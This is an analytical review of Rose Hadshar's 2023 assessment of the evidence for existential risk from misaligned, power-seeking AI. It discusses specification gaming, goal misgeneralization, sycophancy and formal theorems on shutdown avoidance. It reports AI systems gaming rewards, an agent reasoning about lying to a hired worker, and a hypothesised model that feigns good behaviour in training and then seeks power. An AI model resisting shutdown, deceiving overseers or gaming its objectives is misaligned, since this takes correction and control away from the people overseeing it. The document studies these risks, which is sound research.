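# Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence for existential risk from power-seeking AI

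## What the review asked and how it gathered evidence

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. People could cause one on purpose, for example by using AI to develop weapons, or they could lose control of AI systems meant to serve them. In one version of the loss-of-control worry, some AI systems will end up with goals that differ from those their designers or users intended (misalignment). These systems will try to gain power because power is useful for almost any goal, and humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

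In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) asked how well the available evidence supports that argument. She posted the review as a preprint on 27 October 2023 and was a visiting researcher at AI Impacts, a group known for its surveys of AI researchers. She judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive" and thought it did not justify great confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

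The argument became prominent in 2023. In May, hundreds of experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and politicians had begun to discuss the risk too. Evidence on parts of the argument was also growing, and Hadshar thought it was a good time to assess that evidence.

### The argument, and how much of it the review covers

Hadshar broke the argument into four steps:

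1. *Preconditions.* In the not-too-distant future, some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk. They will perform many important tasks at or above human level, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and have situational awareness, which means that they can tell that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.
2. *Misalignment.* Some of these capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals.
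3. *Power-seeking.* Some of the misaligned systems will seek power in order to achieve their goals.
4. *Existential consequences.* This will permanently disempower humanity, and the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The review covers steps two and three but not step four, so an AI system could satisfy both reviewed steps and still fall well short of causing a catastrophe, as readers soon objected. From step one, Hadshar covered only goal-directedness and situational awareness, in an appendix she called shallow.

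The brief treatment of goal-directedness matters because Hadshar thought it plausible that a system must be goal-directed before it can either seek power or show one of the two kinds of misalignment she studied. Much of what she did review therefore depends on a claim that she did not review systematically.

The four steps closely resemble a longer argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, conditional on the earlier premises being true. An appendix to Hadshar's review matches the two arguments, roughly as follows.

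| Carlsmith's premise | Probability (2021) | Closest step in Hadshar | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | Preconditions | Partly, in the appendix |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | None | No |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Misalignment | Yes |
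| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Power-seeking | Yes |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Existential consequences | No |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Existential consequences | No |

Hadshar acknowledged that her claims match Carlsmith's premises only loosely, and in both of the reviewed rows hers is easier to support. Carlsmith's third premise compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. Hadshar claims only that *some* capable systems will develop misaligned goals. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires damage on the scale of about six Hurricane Katrinas, while her power-seeking step has no threshold. A few clear examples in highly capable systems would therefore strongly support Hadshar's versions but do much less to support Carlsmith's.

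Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, which was Carlsmith's personal estimate in April 2021 of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022 the estimate had risen above 10%. Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations stood out at the time.

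They do help to show how much the review does not cover, though. If perfect evidence raised the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 to 100% and nothing else changed, the product would rise from about 5% to about 20%. The remaining doubt would come from premises that Hadshar did not set out to assess.

### Four terms

Specification gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, call centre staff who are rewarded for short calls may hang up on customers.

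In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations because that goal matched the intended one during training. Similarly, a child on a school trip who learns to follow the teacher's yellow coat might later follow a stranger in a yellow coat just as skillfully. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designers wrote down a good objective, unlike specification gaming, where the objective itself is flawed.

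Following Carlsmith, Hadshar defined power-seeking as an AI system's active efforts to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. "Power" here means whatever helps many different agents pursue many different aims. An office manager who hoards budget and staff because both will be useful for any project next year is seeking power in roughly this sense.

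Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to pursue a goal consistently over long periods. Carlsmith illustrates the underlying idea with a trip to New York, for which the traveller buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. This is the weakest of the four terms. Hadshar noted that researchers had not defined it well, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a system is pursuing a goal or following learned habits that usually produce the same result.

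### The literature, a database and a call for examples

Hadshar drew on published research, interviews with six AI researchers and a new public database. She describes her literature search in a single line, with no search terms and no rule for which papers to include, so nobody could repeat the search to check it. AI Impacts' *New report*, which announced the review, describes it only as a review of "some evidence".

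Hadshar (2023) published the database in *Collected empirical evidence for misalignment and power-seeking behavior in AI* on 24 October, three days before the review. It contains observations but no conceptual arguments, and it covers specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, power-seeking and some related topics such as self-improvement. Much of the material comes from two older lists, one of specification gaming and one of goal misgeneralization.

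A collection like this can show that a behaviour happens but not how often, because nobody was collecting the cases in which a system did what its designers wanted. This limitation matters less for claims of the form "some capable AI systems will..." than for claims about rates, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the evidence into a probability.

Hadshar had also found that almost all the examples in existing lists came from demonstrations or from toy environments, meaning simple games and simulations built for research. Databases of real AI incidents existed, but their entries were hard to connect to the claims in the argument. So on 5 September 2023 she posted *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* (2023) on two online forums, asking in particular for cases of goal misgeneralization, specification gaming, deception, power-seeking, self-preservation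 and self-improvement.

The answers provided little evidence. The neatest example was a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner had connected it to a neural network and rewarded it for moving fast without touching its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The same answer listed two incidents with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but the person who posted them could not see how either related to specification gaming. In one, the chatbot insisted to a user that a date in December 2022 was still in the future. In the other, it threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail.

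Another respondent cited a test of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in which an agent built on it reasoned that it should lie to a worker it had hired online. The respondent conceded that the testers had helped the agent and told it to replicate itself, so the test did not show an AI system forming such a plan unprompted. Others sorted self-improvement into types and gave examples such as AI tools that suggest code to programmers. Nobody provided a clear real-world case of goal misgeneralization or spontaneous power-seeking.

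That is weak negative evidence, because a forum thread is not a systematic search and the AI systems widely used in September 2023 could do far less on their own than today's can. Still, these readers knew the subject, and many had strong motives to find good cases.

### The interviews

The interviewers asked each researcher four questions: what they worked on, how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, which evidence for existential risk they found most convincing, and how they would sum up the evidence. According to AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, the third question took up most of the interview time. The review quotes three of the six interviews.

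Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton said there was a strong case that AI will become very powerful but a much more uncertain case for misalignment, and saw no empirical evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time. Hilton also attributed only about half of the existential risk from AI to misalignment. If the same split holds for extinction, the part of the estimate relevant to Hadshar's argument would be roughly 0.5–5%.

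Victoria Krakovna, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 10% over the next 15 years, with misaligned power-seeking as her main concern. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she also guessed loosely that her reasons were roughly 60% conceptual arguments and 40% empirical examples.

An anonymous associate professor of computer science, who also worked on the alignment team of a major AI company, gave the highest estimates, a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance of permanent human disempowerment. The researcher's reasoning in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* has little to do with specification gaming or misgeneralized goals. The researcher expected unchecked competition to turn our descendants into something alien to us, with AI speeding up a change that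 would come anyway, and saw a permanent totalitarian order as the main alternative. Details of what current AI systems can do hardly affected this view, so these estimates bear less on the argument under review than any others in the set.

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different periods, outcomes and causes. Numbers of this size still circulate, and CBS News reported one in September 2026 in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

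### Who was missing

All of the interviewees worked at least part of the time on reducing risk from AI. Hadshar disclosed that she had interviewed no sceptics, because she lacked the resources for a representative sample and expected to learn most from people who already knew the evidence. On the project's page, AI Impacts wrote that its staff had approached researchers they knew or knew of, which was "not a systematic process", and that these researchers had an incentive to read the evidence as stronger than it was. It told readers to treat the interviews as evidence for the risk claims and not as an unbiased review.

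Hadshar's reasoning has some merit. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so a sceptic picked at random might not have known the material. But informed criticism was easy to find. AI Impacts' announcement mentions a list of counterarguments that Katja Grace, who leads the group's surveys, had written the year before, and Hadshar thanked Grace for feedback and support.

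Risk estimates can vary widely depending on who is surveyed. In October 2023, the month of the review, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives the same median for respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the 5% figure cannot be due to people already worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference.

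Hilton's range contains the researchers' 5%. Krakovna's estimate is higher, even though it covers such a short period, and the anonymous professor's 85% is far higher. The interviewees were probably more worried than their field. This does little to weaken the review directly, because Hadshar's verdict contains no probability and does not depend on theirs. Anyone can also check the experiments and proofs she cites.

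The bias matters more where Hadshar relied on the interviewees' judgment. When people who work on AI risk say that the evidence is thin, they are more believable because they are speaking against their own inclination. Hilton said this about power-seeking, and the anonymous professor said it about the whole case, calling the evidence weaker and more speculative than what usually justifies expensive policies. Praise for the conceptual arguments from these interviewees deserves less weight.

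One interviewee, Krakovna, also contributed to all three sources. She supplied most of the interview quotations in the review's footnotes, compiled the older list of specification gaming examples on which the database draws, and is an author of several papers that Hadshar cites, including one of the formal results on power-seeking. Agreement between the literature, the database and the interviews is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent sources would be.

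Krakovna was also the source for one of the review's more consequential interpretations, that examples of power-seeking were missing because the AI systems of 2023 were not yet goal-directed enough to show it. This may well have been right, but a sceptic would have taken the lack of examples as a sign that the theory was wrong, and the interviews included no one to argue that view.

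## How Hadshar graded the evidence

Hadshar judged the observed evidence strong for specification gaming and weak for both goal misgeneralization and power-seeking. However, she rated the conceptual evidence for power-seeking, meaning arguments and formal proofs, as strong. She used no scoring scheme, so readers have to infer her standards from how she treated each example.

### Specification gaming: strong

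Specification gaming had by far the most evidence. Hadshar cited many cases of people gaming targets in economics, education and healthcare, and Krakovna's older list contained more than 70 examples from AI systems.

The best-known example comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored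 20% more on average than human players.

Clark and Amodei said this was harmless and amusing in a video game. DeepMind (2020) used the same case to explain a general hazard. Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and these can change which strategy earns the most reward.

Hadshar's clearest case of real harm is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) found that it used patients' predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

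Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of the extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

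This is good evidence that a badly chosen objective can cause large-scale harm, but "gaming" is a loose description of it. The algorithm predicted costs, as its developers had designed it to, and didn't exploit a loophole. The developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The case is much weaker evidence for Hadshar's broader claim that capable systems will develop misaligned goals.

Neither example shows whether the problem gets worse as AI systems improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using nine faulty rewards in four simulations (road traffic, a COVID-19 response, blood glucose control and an Atari game). They trained agents on the faulty rewards, scored them on the true ones and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

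In one traffic simulation, the true aim was a short average commute, but the networks were rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars onto a highway by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down. But the stranded passengers' commutes became much longer.

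Hadshar's summary of the study, that more capable agents diverge further from the intended goal, is too general. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. One of these was fairly mild, in that larger networks that managed insulin reduced patients' health risk but cost more. In one version of the Atari game, larger networks did better on the true reward as well.

Some of the failures appeared suddenly, which is more worrying than how many there were. In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, so anyone extrapolating from smaller agents would have failed to predict the drop. Pan and colleagues also tried several automatic detectors for misbehaving agents, and each performed poorly on at least one task.

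Even so, Hadshar thought it unclear whether specification gaming would ever be serious enough to pose an existential risk. To cause large-scale harm, the flaw in a goal would have to be subtle enough for people to deploy the system where the stakes are high, and the system's behaviour would then have to depart drastically from what they wanted. The CoastRunners agent doesn't meet the first condition, because its flaw is too obvious for anyone to put it in charge of a real boat. The health algorithm did meet it, because cost looked like an effective measure of need by some tests, but the algorithm could only rank patients, which limited the damage.

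### Goal misgeneralization: weak

Goal misgeneralization arises from distributional shift, a systematic difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters later. Researchers had documented such shifts very widely, which gave Hadshar a reason to expect goal misgeneralization. But she found few examples of it, all from demonstrations and none harmful.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give several examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a coin in a game called CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line. When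 it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. This partly supports Hadshar's low grade, since training data outside the laboratory will often contain at least a few such exceptions. But the levels already varied a great deal in layout, and the improvement came from varying the one feature that had misled the agent, which developers will not always know.

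Hadshar's deeper objection was that behaviour cannot show which goal a system has learned, or whether it has learned one at all. An agent that runs to the right might be heading for the end of the level or the wall behind the coin, or just following a habit. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate the first two explanations by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent went through and kept going in all 114 trials, which suggests that it was not looking for the wall. However, the agent's critic, a component that estimates how good each situation is, gave its highest values to positions at the wall.

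Hadshar wrote that researchers could observe a system's behaviour but not its inner workings. That is slightly too strong, given the work on the critic, though looking inside the agent made its goal harder to name.

Success rates are hard to interpret too. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could mean that the standard agent had at least partly learned to seek coins, but it could also have come from better dodging of monsters and lava.

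A wrong goal can also be hard to tell apart from a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test, under which an agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward but pursuing some goal explains its path better than a fixed routine does. In a tiny grid world, where they could calculate the result, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it headed for the target's old position, and about 7% when it got stuck after its starting point changed. They conceded that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

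Hadshar's own example is an image classifier that had learned to treat rulers in photographs of skin lesions as a sign of cancer. It would fail to identify malignant tumours in more varied photographs. One could say that it had learned the wrong goal, finding rulers, or that it was bad at the right one, detecting cancer. Hadshar thought that people would be unlikely to deploy systems with very wrong goals if those systems also performed badly. This is only reassuring if developers test on photographs in which rulers and cancer don't go together, because otherwise the classifier would appear to perform very well.

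The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and then scoring those outcomes. Improving the agent's predictions will help if they are poor, but if its scoring is wrong, better predictions may only make it more effective at pursuing the wrong outcome.

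Hadshar's two main explanations for the thin evidence were that goal misgeneralization might never affect AI systems to a harmful degree, or that it might appear only in systems more goal-directed than those of 2023. She also suggested that asking about inner goals might be a mistake, because a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. If so, she was too strict in requiring proof of an inner goal. The grade would still be low, because nobody had found a harmful case in a deployed system.

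### Observed power-seeking: weak

Hadshar found no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. The closest candidates were language models. Perez and colleagues (2022) had reported that some models gave answers indicating that they were willing to acquire resources, keep their options open and protect their goals. Hadshar pointed out that giving such answers is different from acting on them, and that a model trained to predict text might give them only because its training data contained similar text.

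She treated sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, in much the same way. Agreeing with users might give a model influence over them, but she thought models were probably just imitating their training data.

Imitation is not a full explanation, however. Earlier in the review, Hadshar reported that sycophancy and expressed desires for power were more common in larger models and in models with more training on human feedback, in which people's ratings guide what a model learns to say. She treated both there as possible specification gaming. Ngo and colleagues also say that sycophancy emerges at scale in models trained this way. Even Krakovna, whom Hadshar quoted on the point, called it a habit that training had "somehow reinforced", which is different from copying. Hadshar's stated reason was too simple, but she was right to give sycophancy little weight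 here, because none of this makes it deliberate power-seeking.

Hadshar's explanation for the missing evidence of power-seeking was also one-sided. She allowed that goal misgeneralization might not matter in practice when she discussed the evidence for it, but for power-seeking she followed Krakovna and cited only the limits of 2023 systems. She presumably left out the sceptical explanation because she found the theory convincing, but then her reading of the observations already depended on the theory. She concluded that it was "plausible but unproven" that some AI systems will seek power.

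### Four tests for evidence

Hadshar never listed her standards, but four questions recur in her discussion of the examples: whether the system was deployed or just a toy, whether it acted or only produced words, whether it was pursuing a goal of its own or whether imitation or habit could explain its behaviour, and whether it did any harm.

| Example | Deployed? | Action or words? | A goal of its own? | Harm? |
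|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | No | Action | It behaved as if it had one | No |
| Health-cost algorithm | Yes | Risk scores that affected care | No sign of one | Yes |
| Faulty rewards in simulations | No | Action | They behaved as if they had one | No |
| CoinRun agent | No | Action | Perhaps, but unclear which | No |
| Language models' stated wish for power | No, test questions | Words | Imitation could explain it | No |

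No example passes all four tests. The health-cost algorithm comes closest, but it is the least like an agent with a goal.

Hadshar also applied the tests unevenly. She asked whether the CoinRun agent really had an inner goal but did not ask this about the health-cost algorithm, which counted towards the strong grade for specification gaming. This is partly justified because she defined specification gaming as a kind of behaviour, which requires no inner goal. But her argument depends on systems developing misaligned goals, and by that standard the evidence for specification gaming is weaker than its grade suggests. I would still rank it above the evidence for goal misgeneralization, because it includes many more examples, some of them from deployed systems.

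### Errors in the review

The review contains several mistakes about its sources. One is its description of a "CoinRun agent" that searches mazes for cheese, which merges two experiments by Langosco and colleagues. Both experiments support Hadshar's point, so the mistake does not affect the grade she gave the evidence.

In an appendix, Hadshar attributes to Langosco and colleagues a result from Ngo and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about situational awareness. Langosco and colleagues trained only game-playing agents. Hadshar did not grade the evidence on situational awareness, so this error doesn't change her verdict either.

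The most significant mistake concerns power-seeking. Hadshar wrote that there were some demonstrations of it in toy environments and gave one example, *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). That paper is a mathematical analysis and involved no trained agent. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. On average, acting immediately is worth 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 5. Waiting is worth the most because a rational human will allow the action only if it is good.

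A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason not to disable its off switch. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain that its action is good, the robot does better by bypassing the human. This is an argument about incentives, so it counts as conceptual evidence.

Without it, the review names no demonstration of power-seeking, although others may have existed. The observed evidence was already weak, and this correction makes it weaker. It also reduces a contradiction between the review's abstract, which says there were no public empirical examples of misaligned power-seeking, and its body, which mentions toy ones. AI Impacts' announcement has the most careful wording, saying that Hadshar could not find any "clear examples".

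### From "inconclusive" to "serious concern"

Hadshar ended by arguing that our inability to confidently rule out existential risk from misaligned power-seeking is "cause for serious concern". Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that conclusion, since many alarming claims can't be confidently ruled out. AI Impacts' announcement adds a missing premise, that the potential harm is extremely severe.

Severity still doesn't justify serious concern without some idea of the probability. A 5% chance of human extinction would clearly justify it, but a one-in-a-trillion chance probably would not. Hadshar gave no probability, so her inference needs some other reason to think the risk is more than negligible.

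According to AI Impacts, the anonymous professor she interviewed had heard a similar objection from critics, who said that if they accepted arguments of this sort, they would also have to believe many other people who make crazy-sounding claims. The professor conceded that such evidence is "easier to spoof" but was convinced anyway, citing a record of good calibration, the accomplished people who shared the belief and the poor quality of the counterarguments. These reasons should not move the critics much, because believers in other alarming claims could often give the same ones.

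The objection weakens the case for expensive policies more than it weakens Hadshar's conclusion. She claimed only that the risk deserves serious concern, which could justify cheaper steps such as further research. She wanted more reviews of the evidence, including evidence against AI risk. Her case also differs from many crazy-sounding claims because one part of it, specification gaming, is well documented.

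The specification gaming observed by 2023 had led to harms such as unfair medical decisions and poor steering in a boat-racing game, which are far less serious than an existential catastrophe. Hadshar relied on conceptual arguments that capable AI systems will seek power to conclude that the risk deserves serious concern.

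## Do the theoretical arguments show that AI will seek power over people?

Hadshar's conclusion depends on her judgment that the conceptual evidence for power-seeking is strong. The theoretical arguments show that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but not that trained AI systems will try to take it from people. Much of the later criticism is about this gap.

### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012. It holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and better technology, because these help with almost anything. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and none at all once someone had switched it off. Carlsmith made a similar argument about power in general in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential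 Risk?*

Bostrom also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If both ideas are right, people could predict some of a very capable system's behaviour, such as resistance to shutdown, without knowing its final goal.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues responded mathematically to critics who had dismissed such arguments as treating machines like ambitious humans. They modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states and always follows the best possible strategy. A reward function, which gives each state a reward, represents the agent's goal. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how much reward the agent could go on to earn from there, averaged over many reward functions.

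Suppose a household robot can either shut down for good or settle permanently in the kitchen, the garage or the garden. Later rewards count as much as immediate ones, so only the state where the robot ends up matters. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the robot does best by staying on.

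To see why, take any order in which shutdown is best and swap its reward with that of each other state in turn:

| | Shutdown | Kitchen | Garage | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Swap with kitchen | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Kitchen |
| Swap with garage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Garage |
| Swap with garden | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Garden |

Swaps turn each of the 6 orders that favour shutdown into three that favour staying on. No two swaps give the same order, so together they produce all 18.

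Turner and colleagues proved that in environments like this one, the orders that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) added a minimum ratio between the two. For example, if three different swaps always turn the agent away from shutdown, at least three times as many orders favour staying on as favour shutdown.

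Turner and Tadepalli also dropped the assumption that the agent follows the best possible strategy. Their argument requires only that people could redirect the agent from one outcome to others by changing its reward function, a property they called retargetability. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, even when it would be rewarded for reaching items elsewhere. Algorithms that explore better can learn to go wherever the reward is. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and therefore more inclined to seek power.

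This could explain why Hadshar found no clear examples of power-seeking in the systems of 2023. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a lack of power-seeking in weak systems doesn't count against it.

Both theorems cover every way of shuffling the rewards, but training favours some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore considered only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, an agent trained to reach a coin at the end of the level could value either the coin or the end of the level.

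They then imagined the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Its behaviour in training gives no information about how it values these new states, so goals with those states' rewards swapped still fit the training, and the same counting argument applies. If the agent can reach *n* states that it can keep returning to, avoiding shutdown is better under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training, or three quarters if there are three such states.

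Krakovna and Kramar listed the assumptions behind this result. The agent must have learned a goal, and training must have selected that goal at random from those that fit its training. The agent must care almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones. Rewards can't be negative, since an agent that expected endless penalties would have a good reason to shut down. The agent must also be unable to return to any state it visited in training.

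That last condition also applies to the shutdown state. If developers had practised shutting the system down during training, the proof would not cover it unless a shutdown in the new situation counts as a different state.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking power from people

Power-seeking has a broader meaning in the theorems than in Hadshar's review. By the theorems' definition, Pac-Man seeks power when he avoids a ghost, because staying alive leaves him more options. Hadshar counted only behaviour that designers did not intend, so her definition would exclude a robot that stays on to finish its work as its designers wanted, while the theorems' definition would include it.

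Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argued that a tendency to avoid shutdown isn't enough to support the argument for catastrophe. It would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to think that a system would try. An agent could just as well keep its options open to benefit humanity or save the whales.

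The best reply is that resisting shutdown already takes some control away from people, and an agent might need much more control to be sure nobody could ever switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they did not prove this, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

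This objection weakens the full argument for existential risk more than it weakens Hadshar's power-seeking step. If a flaw in its goals led an AI system to resist shutdown against its designers' wishes, the system would be seeking power in her sense even if it never harmed anyone.

### Why counting goals is not enough

The theorems count possible goals, but a count gives a probability only if those goals are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli noted in a footnote that training a system on a reward does not ensure that it will pursue that reward in new situations. They also said their view that different rewards would give a system different internal goals was speculative.

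Thorstad illustrated the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If you swapped the values a decent person places on these outcomes, you would get a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways to have bad values, but it doesn't make the person much more likely to have them.

Thorstad also showed that the same counting method can favour a harmless outcome. The shutdown state can be replaced with "Dreamland", a group of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the household robot has 12 places to settle, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in nine cases out of 12. The method then favours Dreamland over the kitchen, garage and garden combined by 3 to 1, the same ratio by which it favoured staying on over shutdown.

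If defenders of the theorems accept this result, they must also accept that developers could greatly reduce the danger just by adding harmless states. Defenders could instead say that a capable agent would recognise the nine states as nearly identical and value them alike. This is more plausible, but it means that we can no longer predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states.

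The best reply is to count only differences that matter to the agent. Turner and Tadepalli did something like this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depended only on which items the agent held. If all nine Dreamland states have the same value, they count as one, and the odds return to 3 to 1 in favour of staying on. But deciding which differences matter to the agent requires evidence about the goals that training produces.

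Krakovna and Kramar give the best formal reply to the old lady example, because they exclude goals that don't fit the agent's training. But they assume the agent's goal is chosen at random from those that remain, which implies that training has no influence on how the agent values unfamiliar states. Yet decent people don't rob old ladies they have never met. Even the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level when the coin moved, rather than picking a new goal at random.

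Ngo and colleagues gave a reply that does not depend on random goals. A system with misaligned goals might behave well in training because it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. Once it detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals. But the process starts only if the system already has misaligned goals, so this explains how they could survive training better than where they come from.

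Thorstad was more optimistic about training, partly because language models understand moral instructions. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. By Hadshar's standards, this is weak evidence, because a model can imitate moral scruples as easily as a desire for power.

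### If goals really were random

Even a random agent might not seek power, because something can be useful without being worth pursuing. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help with many of Gallow's aims, but trying to earn it would take too much time and probably fail. Bostrom's thesis therefore needs a separate argument that agents are likely to pursue the things that would be useful to them.

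Gallow supposed that an agent's desires were random and asked what it would choose. In a single decision, it is just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. When there are more options or several decisions in a row, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, protect its existing desires or keep more choices open for later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to protect existing desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

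Two of the biases Gallow identifies conflict when an agent could seek power. One favors seeking power, because power opens up more choices and so more plans involve seeking it, while the other counts against those plans because their results are less predictable. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

The household robot cares only about the final outcome, but Gallow's agent can also care about how it gets there. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to stop for long enough to take over the world. Gallow concluded that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligent AI would probably lead to existential catastrophe.

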